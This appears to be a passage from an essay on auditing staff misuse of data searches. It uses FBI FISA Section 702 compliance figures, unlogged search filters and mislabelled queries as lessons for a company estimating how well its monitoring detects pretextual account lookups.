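The FBI's own audit office got different figures, judging that 82% of searches met the standard in a sample from April 2020 to March 2021 and 96% did in a later sample. These samples included other surveillance data, and officials thought the office had also become better at applying the standard between audits.

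### Fewer searches after stricter rules

The FBI's experience also suggests that penalties have the drawback that Blocki and colleagues describe. From June 2023, employees found negligent lost access until they completed more training, and repeated negligence led to stricter measures. By November 2024, the FBI had found negligence in six of the more than 800 cases it had decided, but some employees still called the consequences "FISA jail".

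The FBI used 119,383 search terms about Americans in the year to November 2022, but only 5,518 in the year to November 2024 and 7,413 in the year after that. Some of this decline is a success, because employees had been running unnecessary searches. But officials worried that staff were also avoiding searches that could reveal a threat. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed the causes, and no employee interviewed by the Inspector General's staff admitted to being reluctant to search.

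The Justice Department also told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that employees were reading the data by hand instead of searching it. If so, strict rules for searches may have encouraged employees to avoid them. The electricity company should watch for a similar change, such as a fall in ticket sessions while staff export more account lists.

### Searches that the auditors missed

The intelligence community's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports that auditors review 100% of the FBI's searches about Americans, meaning those that FBI employees labelled that way. The auditors check only samples of the rest, and in these they found 66 searches about Americans with the wrong label, or 0.6%. If that rate held for all searches labelled as foreign, about 600 in every 100,000 would have avoided the full review.

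Most of the 66 wrong labels seem to have been mistakes, and one person who relied on outdated guidance chose 37 of them. But before September 2023, an employee deliberately chose the wrong label so they could see the results without writing a reason. A label that decides whether an audit happens is itself a declaration, so the company should have software set it from the account or ticket wherever possible.

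Some searches left no record. The auditors have no direct access to the FBI's search systems and work from logs that the FBI supplies. In about August 2024 they learned of a filter that let employees pick out the messages of particular people who had communicated with a surveillance target. The auditors concluded that using the filter counted as a search, but the system hadn't logged these searches or required a reason or approval for them. They thought most of the searches would probably have met the standard, but couldn't check without records. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with logging.

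The problem apparently went further. The American Prospect (2026), citing The New York Times, reported in May that the surveillance court had ordered intelligence agencies to redesign their filter tools to follow the rules for searches about Americans, but the court's opinion remained secret. In October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the government of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain an opinion that it says describes "major compliance problems".

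The 98.6% compliance rate for the year from April 2024 therefore covers only searches that the system logged and an employee labelled correctly. Before trusting a similar figure, the electricity company should view a test account through every route it can find, including filters, exports and reports, and confirm that each route creates a log entry.

The rate is also a poor measure of how often employees invent reasons. The auditors ask employees for supporting information, but the published categories mainly concern typing errors, weak facts and missing approvals. An employee with a personal motive could still write a justification that fits a real investigation.

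### Estimating the detection rate

Since June 2023 the FBI has referred one employee for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct in searching. That could mean that such misconduct is very rare or that the auditors seldom recognize it. If C is the number of offenders caught and N the number who exist, the detection rate is

d = C / N

and N is unknown. The officers caught with Flock's anomaly detection raise the same difficulty. An increase in C doesn't settle it, because either more misuse or better detection could cause one.

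Planted test cases give the company a known number of pretexts to detect. It could create 40 pretext sessions on invented customer accounts, mix them with ordinary work and hide from reviewers which ones are planted. If the scheme catches 30, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 86%. If it also caught six real pretexts in the same period, there were probably around eight in total.

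The company will overestimate its detection rate if the planted cases use clumsier pretexts than real employees do. The testers should base some cases on past misuse and include some that use a genuine ticket as cover. They should also report the detection rate for each type of case, because a scheme that catches every invented ticket number may miss every real ticket used as cover.

Random audits can find kinds of misuse that nobody thought to plant. The company investigates every flagged session, together with a random share r of the sessions that nothing flagged. If it finds C pretexts among the flags and u in the random sample, then

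estimated detection rate = C / (C + u/r)

Pretexts are rare, so a random audit finds few of the ones the monitor misses. In the example with 10,000 sessions, the monitor misses two pretexts, and a 10% random sample would probably include neither. Over 250,000 sessions, roughly a year's work, the monitor would catch about 200 pretexts and miss 50. A 10% sample would find about five of those 50, so the monitor's estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a plausible range from 63% to 93%. The sample would also require nearly 25,000 audits, or about 2,500 hours at six minutes each.

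The company can reduce the work by sampling a larger share of sensitive sessions, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates misuse. It should still sample a few sessions from every group, including those it would skip under the audit game, because it can't estimate misuse in a group it never examines.

Like the second person who approves a sensitive task, an auditor needs evidence that the monitor didn't have. Otherwise u will be too low.

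Two separate reviews of the same sessions give another way to estimate the total number of pretexts. If one reviewer finds n₁ pretexts, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly n₁n₂/m. If the reviewers find 20 and 15, with 12 in common, the estimate is 25, of which they found 23 between them. The method requires the reviewers to work independently, and the estimate will be too low if they miss the same difficult cases.

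Two FBI offices reviewed every labelled search about an American, but they shared information, and each office's findings could influence the other's. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found it was often hard to tell which office had identified a violation. It considered much of the work duplicated and recommended dividing it up. A company with two review teams could divide most of the sessions between them and have both teams review a small random share without seeing each other's results.
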